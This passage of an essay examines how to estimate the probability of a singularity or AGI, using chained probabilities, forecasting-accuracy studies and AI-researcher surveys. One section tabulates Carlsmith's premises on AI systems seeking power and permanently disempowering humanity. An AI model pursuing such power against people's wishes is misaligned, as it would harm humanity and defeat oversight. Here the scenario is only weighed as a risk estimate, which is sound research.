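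But the 0.3 is itself the reader's probability that an argument about the distant future is sound, and somebody who considers a probability for a singularity premature may well say the same about this one. She would probably find it easier to judge, because she can check the argument's steps and ask how similar arguments have fared. If she then had to buy or sell a $1 ticket on a singularity, her support and plausibility would give her only a range from 26 to 85 cents, so Elga's two bets would be a problem for her too.

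## Building a probability from a chain of steps

A person who can't say how likely a singularity is may find it easier to judge the steps that would lead to one. Nielsen based his 2011 estimate on this idea. He multiplied the probabilities of his three events, human-level machines within 100 years (A), their rapid self-improvement (B) and the transformation of the world (C):

*p*(C) = *p*(C|B) × *p*(B|A) × *p*(A)

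The bar means "given," so *p*(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens.

### Nielsen's ranges

Counting 1,000 equally likely futures shows why the formula holds. Human-level machines appear in 500 of them, the machines improve themselves in 200 of those 500, and the world changes in 100 of those 200. A singularity happens in 100 of the 1,000 futures, or 10 percent, which is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5. The multiplication works because Nielsen defined the events so that C can't happen without B, or B without A. It works for any probabilities, so the formula isn't evidence for 10 percent over 1 percent or 60 percent.

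The result therefore depends entirely on the probabilities assigned to the steps. For each step, Nielsen gave the lowest and highest values he thought a reasonable person could defend, and a narrower range for people with moderate views.

| Step | Widest range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
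| All three | 0.2 to 73 percent | 1 to 51 percent |

Nielsen set these limits because he thought nobody understood the subject well enough for extreme probabilities, such as 0.01 for A. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that intelligence may require quantum effects, but Nielsen believed Penrose would admit how speculative this was. Nielsen also had trouble taking 0.99 seriously, because human-level machines might depend on some unknown effect that is extremely hard to engineer, and because he saw at least a few percent chance of a major setback to civilization within the century.

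One reader worried that this reasoning would give respectable probabilities to "tea-cups in the sky" and anything else people lack information about. Nielsen replied by considering a teapot orbiting Saturn. It could have got there only on one of the few missions to Saturn, and engineers control the weight of these spacecraft so tightly that they would have noticed it. People therefore know enough to give the teapot a tiny probability. The reader, who had considered the singularity "tosh," became somewhat less dismissive. Nielsen's answer is good, but it requires someone to judge how much people know about each step.

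Nielsen was criticizing people who assert a very low probability. The reader who suggested a range starting at one in a billion thought that Nielsen had it backward, and that knowing less should only widen the range. But a person who gives that range is only declining to rule out a probability of one in a billion. If she used the same range for all three steps, the product would run from one in 10²⁷ to almost 1, and she would have learned nothing from the calculation.

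Nielsen's lowest figure, 0.2 percent, belongs to someone who is as pessimistic as he allows about every step. Someone who is merely unsure which values are right would get a figure in between. If she considers all values in his widest ranges equally likely, and thinks that being wrong about one step says nothing about the others, she should multiply the midpoints:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 0.14.

The range from 0.2 to 73 percent therefore describes how far reasonable people could disagree, and a single person doesn't have to be that uncertain.

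### Eight steps instead of three

A commenter who signed as "Anon2" objected that the result depended on how many steps Nielsen had listed. One could add a step between B and C, such as whether the machines will care about the physical world at all. Nielsen replied that this would change nothing, because the probabilities of the two smaller steps have to multiply to the old *p*(C|B). Anon2 answered that the product would differ if someone gave each smaller step Nielsen's range of 0.2 to 0.9, since it would then run from 0.04 to 0.81.

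Anon2 went on to write out a chain with eight main steps:

1. No catastrophe destroys too much of the world's industry.
2. Someone invents software capable of human-level intelligence.
3. Someone builds hardware powerful enough to run it.
4. Someone puts the two together.
5. People let the system run long enough to reach human level.
6. Someone, or the system itself, finds a way for it to become more intelligent.
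7. It does so on a large scale.
8. It transforms the world instead of, for example, leaving Earth.

Anon2 argued that even the fourth step might fail, because the ancient Greeks had a steam engine and the other parts of a steamship but never combined them. If each step's probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, the number of steps greatly affects the overall probability.

| Number of steps | Lowest product | Highest product |
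|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 90 percent |
| 2 | 1 percent | 81 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 73 percent |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 43 percent |

Nielsen replied that three steps separate inventing the software from having a system that reaches human level. If each has a probability of 0.1, then once somebody has designed a working AI, there is only one chance in a thousand that anyone will get it running. Nielsen didn't believe a reasonable person could think that. He had made a similar point about a chain in which people restrict the machines they build. Giving each of four steps a probability of 0.5 looks reasonable, but it implies a chance of more than 93 percent that people would keep the machines restricted. He could think of almost no important technology that had stayed restricted for long.

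Nielsen is right that a value that is reasonable for any one step may be unreasonable for all of them at once. Multiplying the steps gives a probability for the whole chain, and people may have evidence against that probability. Anon2 calculated that if A has a probability of at least 0.1 and consists of three equally likely steps, each step must have a probability of at least 0.46.

But the same calculation creates a problem at the top of Nielsen's range. If A can have a probability of 0.9, its three steps can each have one of about 0.97. Nielsen had trouble accepting values that high for his own steps because, he argued, nobody understands the subject well enough. Nobody understands the smaller steps much better, so ignorance alone can't explain why the limit should be 0.9 for A and 0.97 for each of its steps. The principle of indifference has the same problem, since the probabilities it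 gives depend on how the possibilities are listed. Anon2 is therefore right that Nielsen needed a reason to apply his ranges to these three events, rather than to eight smaller ones or directly to the singularity.

He had a partial reason for the lower limit. While preparing the post, he had broken A down in several ways, including global disasters and an end to Moore's law, and couldn't get much below 0.1 without an implausible step. These attempts support the limit better than a general lack of insight does, but he hadn't spent much time on them and didn't publish them.

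Nielsen's test also applies to his own chain. His lowest values imply that once human-level machines exist, there is only a 2 percent chance (0.1 × 0.2) that they will improve themselves and transform the world. Someone who accepted those values would have to be 98 percent sure that machines nobody had yet built would not do this. If Nielsen considered that as overconfident as giving A a probability of 0.01, he should have raised the bottom of his range. A minimum of 0.1 for the two later steps combined would raise it to 1 percent.

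### When people's own estimates do not multiply

Another of Nielsen's commenters accepted the formula but denied that people's estimates follow it. If you ask someone for the probability of an event, and then for the probability of each step toward it, the product of the step probabilities probably won't match the first answer. The commenter thought people avoid extreme figures and can't reliably tell one in ten thousand from one in ten million. More steps would improve the estimate if these errors were random, but each step makes it worse if they all go in one direction, so the commenter recommended asking only for the final probability.

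People's probability estimates can be inconsistent when an event is split into parts. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people estimated a 58 percent chance that a random death in the United States was due to natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their estimates of 22, 18 and 33 percent added up to 73 percent.

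To test whether people had taken the mention of particular diseases as a hint that these were common, Tversky and Koehler told people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A person's own phone number gives no hint about the answer, yet the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent. Experts make similar errors. In a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, car mechanics' estimates of how often a particular part keeps a car from starting depended on whether the list mentioned its components.

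Describing an event by its parts is called unpacking. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking an event raises its judged probability, while unpacking the alternative lowers it. Any step in Nielsen's chain can fail, so a list of steps is also a list of ways for a singularity not to happen. A longer list may therefore make a singularity seem less likely, even to someone who doesn't multiply the probabilities of the steps.

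Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found a related error called partition dependence, in which people's probabilities are biased toward an equal share for each listed possibility. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such a judgment as a weighted mixture of the equal share and the support the person actually finds for the event.

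Suppose, using invented numbers, that a woman's knowledge supports a 10 percent probability of a singularity by 2100, but that a fifth of her judgment comes from giving each possible outcome an equal share of the probability.

| Possibilities on the list | Her probability for a singularity by 2100 |
|---|---|
| By 2100; in the 22nd century; in the 23rd; later; never | 12 percent |
| By 2100; not by 2100 | 18 percent |
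| By 2050; 2051 to 2075; 2076 to 2100; later or never | 23 percent |

Each step in a chain has two possible outcomes, so this bias pulls her estimate for each step toward 50 percent. If the right probability for each of eight steps is 95 percent, the right product is 66 percent, but she would give each step 86 percent and get a product of 30 percent. When the steps are unlikely, the bias makes the product too high instead. If the right probability for each of three steps is 10 percent, she would give each 18 percent and get a product almost six times too high.

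Asking directly for the final probability, as Nielsen's commenter recommended, does not avoid this problem, because "yes or no" is also a list. People's answers to the two sides of a question also don't always add up to 1. In experiments that Idson, Krantz and colleagues report in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, the two answers added up to more than 1 in some cases and less in others.

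### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky called the misuse of such chains the "multiple-stage fallacy." His example was an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who thought Donald Trump had to get through six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him at most an even chance at each stage, or less than 2 percent overall, but Trump won the nomination the next year.

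Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes the three problems Yudkowsky saw in estimates built from a chain of steps. When people estimate each stage, they forget to assume that all the earlier stages have succeeded, or do so but don't change their expectations enough. They overlook other ways to the same result. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a skeptic who lists enough stages can make anything look nearly impossible.

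An invented model of Trump's campaign shows how much passing the earlier stages can raise the chance of passing later ones. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that his support was solid, giving him a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, and that otherwise his chance at each stage was 45 percent. His chance of passing the first stage was then about 50 percent. But if he passed the first five, his support was probably solid, and his chance of passing the sixth was about 80 percent. His chance of passing all six was 6 percent, almost four times what six independent 50 percent chances would give. The same reasoning applies to a singularity. If people build human-level machines sooner than expected, intelligence is probably easier to engineer than it seemed, so self-improvement should seem more likely too.

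Yudkowsky had also called Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps and knew of no other route with a serious chance of success. He agreed that it is hard to imagine fully how surprising the earlier successes would be, but he thought that going through the steps protects people from excessive optimism about plans. He added that businesses often use this method to predict what share of potential customers will buy, and that it works much better than guessing the share directly. This is decent evidence for the method, but those businesses can usually measure how many people complete each step, and nobody has such data for a singularity.

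Leaving out other routes can make an estimate much too low. One of Nielsen's commenters pointed out that machines might transform the world without becoming more intelligent than people, because human-level software could run faster than a brain and anyone could copy it. If so, C can happen without B, and the formula needs another term. Suppose that A has a probability of 0.5, B given A also has 0.5, and C given B has 0.8. Nielsen's formula gives 20 percent. If human-level machines that don't improve themselves would still transform the world with a probability of 0.4, that adds

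0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1,

for a total of 30 percent. Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, expected people to grow artificial brains by 2100 even if computers disappointed. That might lead to a singularity without A.

Enthusiasts can misuse lists too. Someone who names eight independent routes to a singularity and gives each a 20 percent chance of success will conclude that there is an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeds. As with a list of steps, the total may look unreasonable even if each estimate looks reasonable.

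### Ten steps and six premises

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) multiplies the probabilities of ten steps. The forecast is for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, so the steps include cheap robots and a huge expansion of chip production. The probabilities range from 16 to 95 percent, and their product is 0.4 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds," but argue that each of their probabilities assumes the earlier steps succeeded. For example, they think war and strict regulation become more likely if AGI is on its way.

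Nielsen's test is useful for the last five steps, which are about avoiding derailment by regulation, delays that AI itself causes, war, pandemics and depressions. The probabilities of these steps multiply to 0.38. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders therefore put the chance that something will still prevent transformative AGI by 2043 at 62 percent, even if the technology is ready and factories are producing enough chips. That claim is strong but not absurd. Without those five steps, the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 would still be only about 1 percent, so most of the dispute is about the technology.

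In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith used six premises to estimate the risk that AI systems will seek power against people's wishes and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future. He gave the probabilities below, each conditional on the premises before it. A group of superforecasters considered the same premises in 2023.

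| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Building highly capable AI that plans and understands power is feasible | 65 percent | 80 percent |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80 percent | 90 percent |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40 percent | 58 percent |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65 percent | 25 percent |
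| They permanently disempower nearly everyone | 40 percent | 5 percent |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95 percent | 40 percent |
| Product | 5 percent | 0.2 percent |

When the superforecasters estimated the probability of the whole sequence, their median was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians for the six premises. They may each have been consistent, because a group's medians needn't multiply to its overall median even if each member's estimates multiply correctly. Kokotajlo, who also reviewed the argument, gave the premises probabilities that multiply to about 44 percent but put the overall risk at 65 percent. He may have been inconsistent, or he may have counted catastrophes that don't involve all six premises.

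Carlsmith discussed most of these problems himself. He described his total as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, and thought he might add a percentage point or two for that. He also rewrote the argument with three premises and got about 5 percent again, but this is a weak check because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent. His total ranged from about 1 percent with optimistic values to 40 percent with pessimistic ones. His main estimate varied from 1 to 10 percent, depending partly on his mood. By May 2022, about a year after first publishing the report, he had raised that estimate to more than 10 percent.

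Such an unstable number is hardly more precise than a guess, but the chain shows where people disagree, which comparing 5 percent with 1 percent does not. The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to twice Carlsmith's figure, while those for the last three multiply to about a fiftieth of his. They were more inclined than he was to expect dangerous AI, and far less inclined to expect it to do great damage and take over.

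A chain of steps doesn't show which way of dividing up the problem is fair. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares called Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate of the risk "much too low." He thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right, so the argument for survival should be the one with a long list of steps.

### Starting from near-ignorance

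Tom Davidson almost entirely avoided choosing steps. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort people put into it and that nobody has built AGI. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036.

He began with a rule that Laplace used for the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. If every year has the same unknown chance of success, and all possible values of that chance are equally likely at the start, then after *n* years of failure the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). By the end of 2020, AI researchers had failed for 64 years, so the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021 and about a 20 percent chance by the end of 2036.

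Davidson rejected this result because the rule gives AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten. Like Nielsen's ranges, the rule also gives different answers depending on how finely someone divides the same process. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years is 99 percent, and if it lasts two years, 83 percent.

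He therefore replaced the 50 percent with a much lower chance for the first year. In the simplest version of his rule, if that chance is 1/*N*, the chance after *n* failures is

1/(*N* + *n*).

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364, for 2022 it is 1 in 365 if 2021 fails, and so on. The probability that all 16 years fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 0.958,

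since each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it. That leaves a 4.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the first ten years | Chance from 2021 to 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91 percent | 20 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 9 percent | 9 percent |
| 1 in 300 | 3 percent | 4 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 percent | 1.5 percent |

Davidson chose values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 based on several reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He considered these comparisons fairly weak. He also tried measuring effort in researchers' working time or computing power instead of years, which gave higher probabilities because both were growing fast. Overall, he put the probability of AGI at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, allowing for some chance that it is impossible. He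 considered anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible for 2036.

Someone could have guessed 8 percent without the calculation, but it shows how little the years of failure up to 2020 should count against AGI. Those 64 failures reduce a yearly chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 364. Suppose a skeptic in 2021 gave AGI less than a 1 percent chance of arriving by 2036, and her only evidence was the years of failure. Under the simple rule, she would have had to think in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of taking more than about 1,500 years.

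Davidson's work also helps with the dispute between Nielsen and Anon2. He considered versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, but kept the chance of completing them all within the first 100 years the same. Starting from the first-year chance of 1 in 300, he calculated the probability of AGI by 2036 as 4.2 percent for one achievement, 5.4 percent for two and 6.9 percent for a hundred. More requirements made early success less likely and moved some of that probability to later years. Adding steps therefore lowers the result only if a forecaster doesn't raise the probability of each step to compensate. She may have good reason not to if the longer list reminds her of a difficulty she had overlooked.

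A commenter quoted in *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the method useless, because there is no clear "first trial" of building AGI and so no sensible probability that it would succeed. Davidson can answer that he doesn't mean the trials literally, and that he uses the first-year figure only to express how hard AGI looked at the start. But that figure is his most important number, and he would still be choosing it largely by judgment.

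The method also leaves out how close researchers are to success, which Davidson acknowledges some people consider the most important evidence. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the version that counts years will lower the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, regardless of how much AI's abilities have grown since 2020.

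## Whether long-range technology forecasts have carried information

Nielsen's ranges, Carlsmith's premises and Davidson's first-year chance all depend on somebody's judgment about the distant future. One premise of the prematurity argument is that there is no reason yet to trust such judgment, because forecasters get no feedback on predictions this far ahead. Nobody has feedback on a singularity, but people have made other long-range forecasts for decades, and the target dates of many have passed. If those forecasts did better than guesses, or better than a simple rule such as "nothing will change," the premise is weaker than it looks.

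### Old lists of inventions

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" (best) to "What?" (worst). About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of "Okay" or better. The prediction that businesses would use computers everywhere impressed the experts. They gave their worst ratings to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and cheap missile defense.

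Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they expected about that share to come true. He points out that they gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations even odds "give or take a factor of five," which means probabilities from 17 to 83 percent, so they must have put the main list higher. If they gave each of the 100 a probability of 0.9, their Brier score was

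0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45.

They would have scored 0.25 by saying 50 percent every time.

This is very poor calibration, but the list may still have been informative. Getting 45 percent right would be impressive if other experts in 1967 had expected only 20 percent of these innovations, and unimpressive if they had expected 60 percent, but nobody asked them. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its capabilities were already rising steadily in 1967 while its costs fell.

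Later studies give very different impressions of how accurate such forecasts are. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel. They compare their results with those of Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, and with Parente and Anderson-Parente's study of 18 predictions from 1981 about mental health care.

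| Study | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 | Experts rated the forecast "Okay" or better on average | 45 percent |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 30 | The technology existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76 percent |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 | The event happened, or failed to happen, as predicted | 72 percent |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The event happened close to the predicted year | 14 percent |

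Much of the difference comes from how the forecasts were scored. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30 percent of the forecast's time horizon in either direction. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a technology would appear in 2020, and it appeared in 2003. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success because the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the technology appeared almost ten years before their window opened.

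Fye and colleagues allowed more years of error for longer forecasts, yet those still did much worse. Forecasts of up to ten years were right 38 or 39 percent of the time. Fye and colleagues concluded that long-range forecasts did worse than random guesses, but that depends on the period over which the event could have happened. A forecast 20 years ahead counts as right if the event falls within a 12-year window. If the event was equally likely at any time in the next 40 years, a fixed guess of 20 years would be right 30 percent of the time. If the period was 120 years, the same guess would be right 10 percent of the time. The long-range forecasts' success rate of 14 percent is worse than chance on the first assumption and better on the second.

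Kott and Perconti's 76 percent is also hard to interpret. They had no simple forecasting rule to compare it with, and some of the predictions were easy. One was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks could already fire laser-guided missiles in the 1980s. When a forecaster had written that a technology might be available if research went well, Kott and Perconti scored the prediction as if it said the technology would be available. The ten people who judged the predictions all worked for the US Army. Kott and Perconti also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee, which they call a profound limitation. This matters a great deal for a singularity, because a forecaster could be right about every technology she listed and still miss an invention that made them all obsolete.

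They did find the same difference between fields as Albright. Predictions about sensors, communications and other information technologies averaged 87 percent, against 65 percent for weapons, vehicles and other physical technologies. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI, but better sensors and faster networks are improvements to existing technology, and the arrival of a machine that designs its own successors may depend less on a steady trend.

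Carie Mullins, who had worked with Fye, led a larger study for the US Defense Department in 2012, and its results were more favorable to forecasters. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Six of the eight forecasting methods did better than a theoretical random guess, and extrapolating numerical trends did best. But the team could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would succeed, so knowing a forecast's method was not enough to judge whether to believe it.

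Fye and colleagues had also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. This finding fits Yudkowsky's view that the timing of an intelligence explosion is much harder to guess than whether there will be one. It also suggests that human judgment is better suited to Nielsen's question about a whole century than to a question about which year.

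### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

Muehlhauser looked for better evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded that it was hard to learn much from old forecasts. Many were too vague. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but none could have done an ordinary office job, and the forecast doesn't specify which of these counts. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check. One gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available sources disagreed with each other or used a different age.

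Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Few had much reason to try hard, since nobody had firm plans to check the results.

Muehlhauser's employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, paid Mullins for a further study of at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which didn't suit some of them. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985, but it was marked as wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. The forecast that "Fusion power will not be a significant source of energy" in 2000 doesn't fit the method either, since it gives no date for anything to happen. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the results. He was also unconvinced by the model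 of random guessing in this study and in the one by Fye and colleagues.

His review gives little reason to trust long-range forecasts, but it doesn't show that the forecasts were bad. It also weakens the claim that feedback is impossible. Much of the feedback is missing because forecasters wrote vaguely, gave no probabilities and kept no comparison group. Forecasters today can avoid all three mistakes, though they will still have to wait for the outcomes.

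### Probabilities that came due after 25 years

Philip Tetlock avoided most of these mistakes in a small study of world politics. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about 40 possible secessions and border changes. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023).

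They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. The first always predicts no change, and the second uses the actual frequency of such changes as its probability for every question, though nobody could have known that frequency in advance. The table shows Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts (lower is better).

| Forecaster or rule | New nuclear powers | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
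| Always predicts no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Always gives the true frequency | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The forecasters beat both rules. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, and 9 percent to those that didn't. The probabilities were also well calibrated. Specialists in border disputes did no better than non-specialists, but even on borders, forecasters gave much higher probabilities to changes that happened than to those that didn't. If this is right, people can give useful probabilities for events 25 years away.

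The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, became declared nuclear powers. The specialists' advantage therefore depends heavily on the probabilities they gave those three, and someone who had followed the news could have guessed that they were more likely than Sweden to become nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they describe the result as coming from "easy questions in a placid period of history." It may not apply to a singularity, which would involve fast and turbulent change.

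The forecasters also could not express small probabilities. They had to choose from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and were told to round down to zero if that was closer. Of all answers, 65 percent were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone could tell a 1 percent chance from a 4 percent chance, which is about how much Nielsen's most skeptical reasonable person differs from a slightly less skeptical one.

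In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5 percent | 13 percent |
| 25 years | 11 percent | 18 percent |
| 50 years | 29 percent | 30 percent |
| 100 years | 40 percent | 42 percent |

The specialists have the better scores so far because there has been no nuclear war. Their record doesn't help in deciding whose forecast for the century to trust, because the two groups give almost the same one. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. People who give a low probability to a catastrophe, or to a singularity, look like the better forecasters until it happens.

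Tetlock had once been more pessimistic about long-range forecasts, writing that experts' accuracy in his earlier research declined toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had expected. The typical gap between experts' probabilities and what happened was about 15 percentage points for forecasts one or two years ahead, and about 16 for forecasts mostly three to five years ahead. The experts predicted little of the variation in outcomes at either range, about 16 percent at the shorter and 13 percent at the longer.

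### Whether exact numbers help

Forecasters who can tell likely events from unlikely ones may still not be able to tell 20 percent from 25. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this for short-range forecasts in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to coarser values, such as those that correspond to the words intelligence analysts use for probability. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so it must have removed information.

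The formula for the Brier score shows how much rounding can cost. If an event has a probability *p* and a forecaster announces *q*, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)².

The first term on the right is the same whatever she announces. The second is the penalty for announcing the wrong number. Someone who rounds a correct 25 percent down to 20 adds only 0.0025 to her expected score. Luck changes the score on a single question by far more, so detecting the penalty takes a great many questions. Friedman and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but nobody has that many about events decades away.

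Their result may also depend on conditions that a singularity forecast lacks. According to Muehlhauser, most forecasts in that tournament looked one to six months ahead. The forecasters could revise their figures when news arrived, and they soon learned the outcomes. Friedman and colleagues found that precision helped at more than just the shortest of these ranges, but their comparison covered only a short span.

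In unpublished data from the same tournament, ordinary forecasters were hardly better than chance at choosing the right side of 50 percent about a year before a question closed. Superforecasters were much better than chance, and roughly as accurate a year ahead as four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with accuracy declining slowly over longer periods. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* compares forecasts from public platforms, but there are too many confounding factors to draw a confident conclusion. For example, people tend to ask different kinds of questions about the next month than about the next decade, so a difference in accuracy may come from the questions.

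### Forecasts of AI

Forecasters have a shorter record on AI, but it is more relevant to a singularity. The 2022 tournament on existential risk, which Tetlock helped organize, included questions whose answers would be known within a few years. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored some of them and found that both AI experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI.

One question was when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. It happened in 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across this question and three tests of AI ability, the experts had given what happened an average probability of about 25 percent, and the superforecasters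 about 10 percent.

The experts did better than the superforecasters, but the four questions are related, so they are weaker evidence than four independent questions would be. If AI improves faster than people expect, it will probably beat their forecasts on all four at once. The superforecasters also gave a much lower probability than the experts to human extinction from AI. Their near-term errors don't show that this estimate was too low as well, because the institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. Someone who underestimates how quickly machines will learn mathematics may still be right about how dangerous they will be.

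Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 88 percent, but the actual score was 81 percent. Forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by a larger margin. Some had not extended the existing trend because they thought the test was very hard. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, which might have brought unwelcome attention to what their models could do.

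The second reason is about corporate behavior, not technology, and it made a difference within a single year. A forecaster looking a hundred years ahead has to deal with companies, governments and laws that don't exist yet. Forecasters can also be wrong about AI over very short periods, as they were a week before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

### Two wordings of almost the same question

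Tests like these assume that forecasters have a probability in mind before anyone asks. Surveys of AI researchers give some reason to doubt it. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of people who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would do work better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked some respondents about tasks and others about occupations. The table shows the year by which the combined probability reaches 50 percent for each question.

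| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answer far more than another year of AI progress did, even though ChatGPT had appeared in 2022.

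Each researcher answered only one version, so none necessarily contradicted herself. But Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions. Before answering, the group asked about occupations considered particular jobs, including one that they thought machines would take over very late. This may have made them think of the hardest cases, much like the unpacking effect Tversky and Koehler found.

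Since that survey, AI has reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad, and the groups that maintain Lean have certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the dates in the table show what researchers expected before these results. A new survey would probably give earlier dates, but it wouldn't explain why the two questions got such different answers.

Even researchers who answered the same question disagreed enormously. In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that their combined forecasts had 80 percent intervals that ran from years to centuries. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* similarly criticizes the long-range answers in a forecasting tournament because they "read more like opinion polls" than predictions. That description also fits the researchers' survey, since the wording of the question affected the answers so much. Such a survey can still provide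 information, but mainly about the people who answer it.

### From 50 years to 5

Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. The passage of time alone would have reduced it to about 45. The forecasters may have learned something, or they may never have had a firm opinion.

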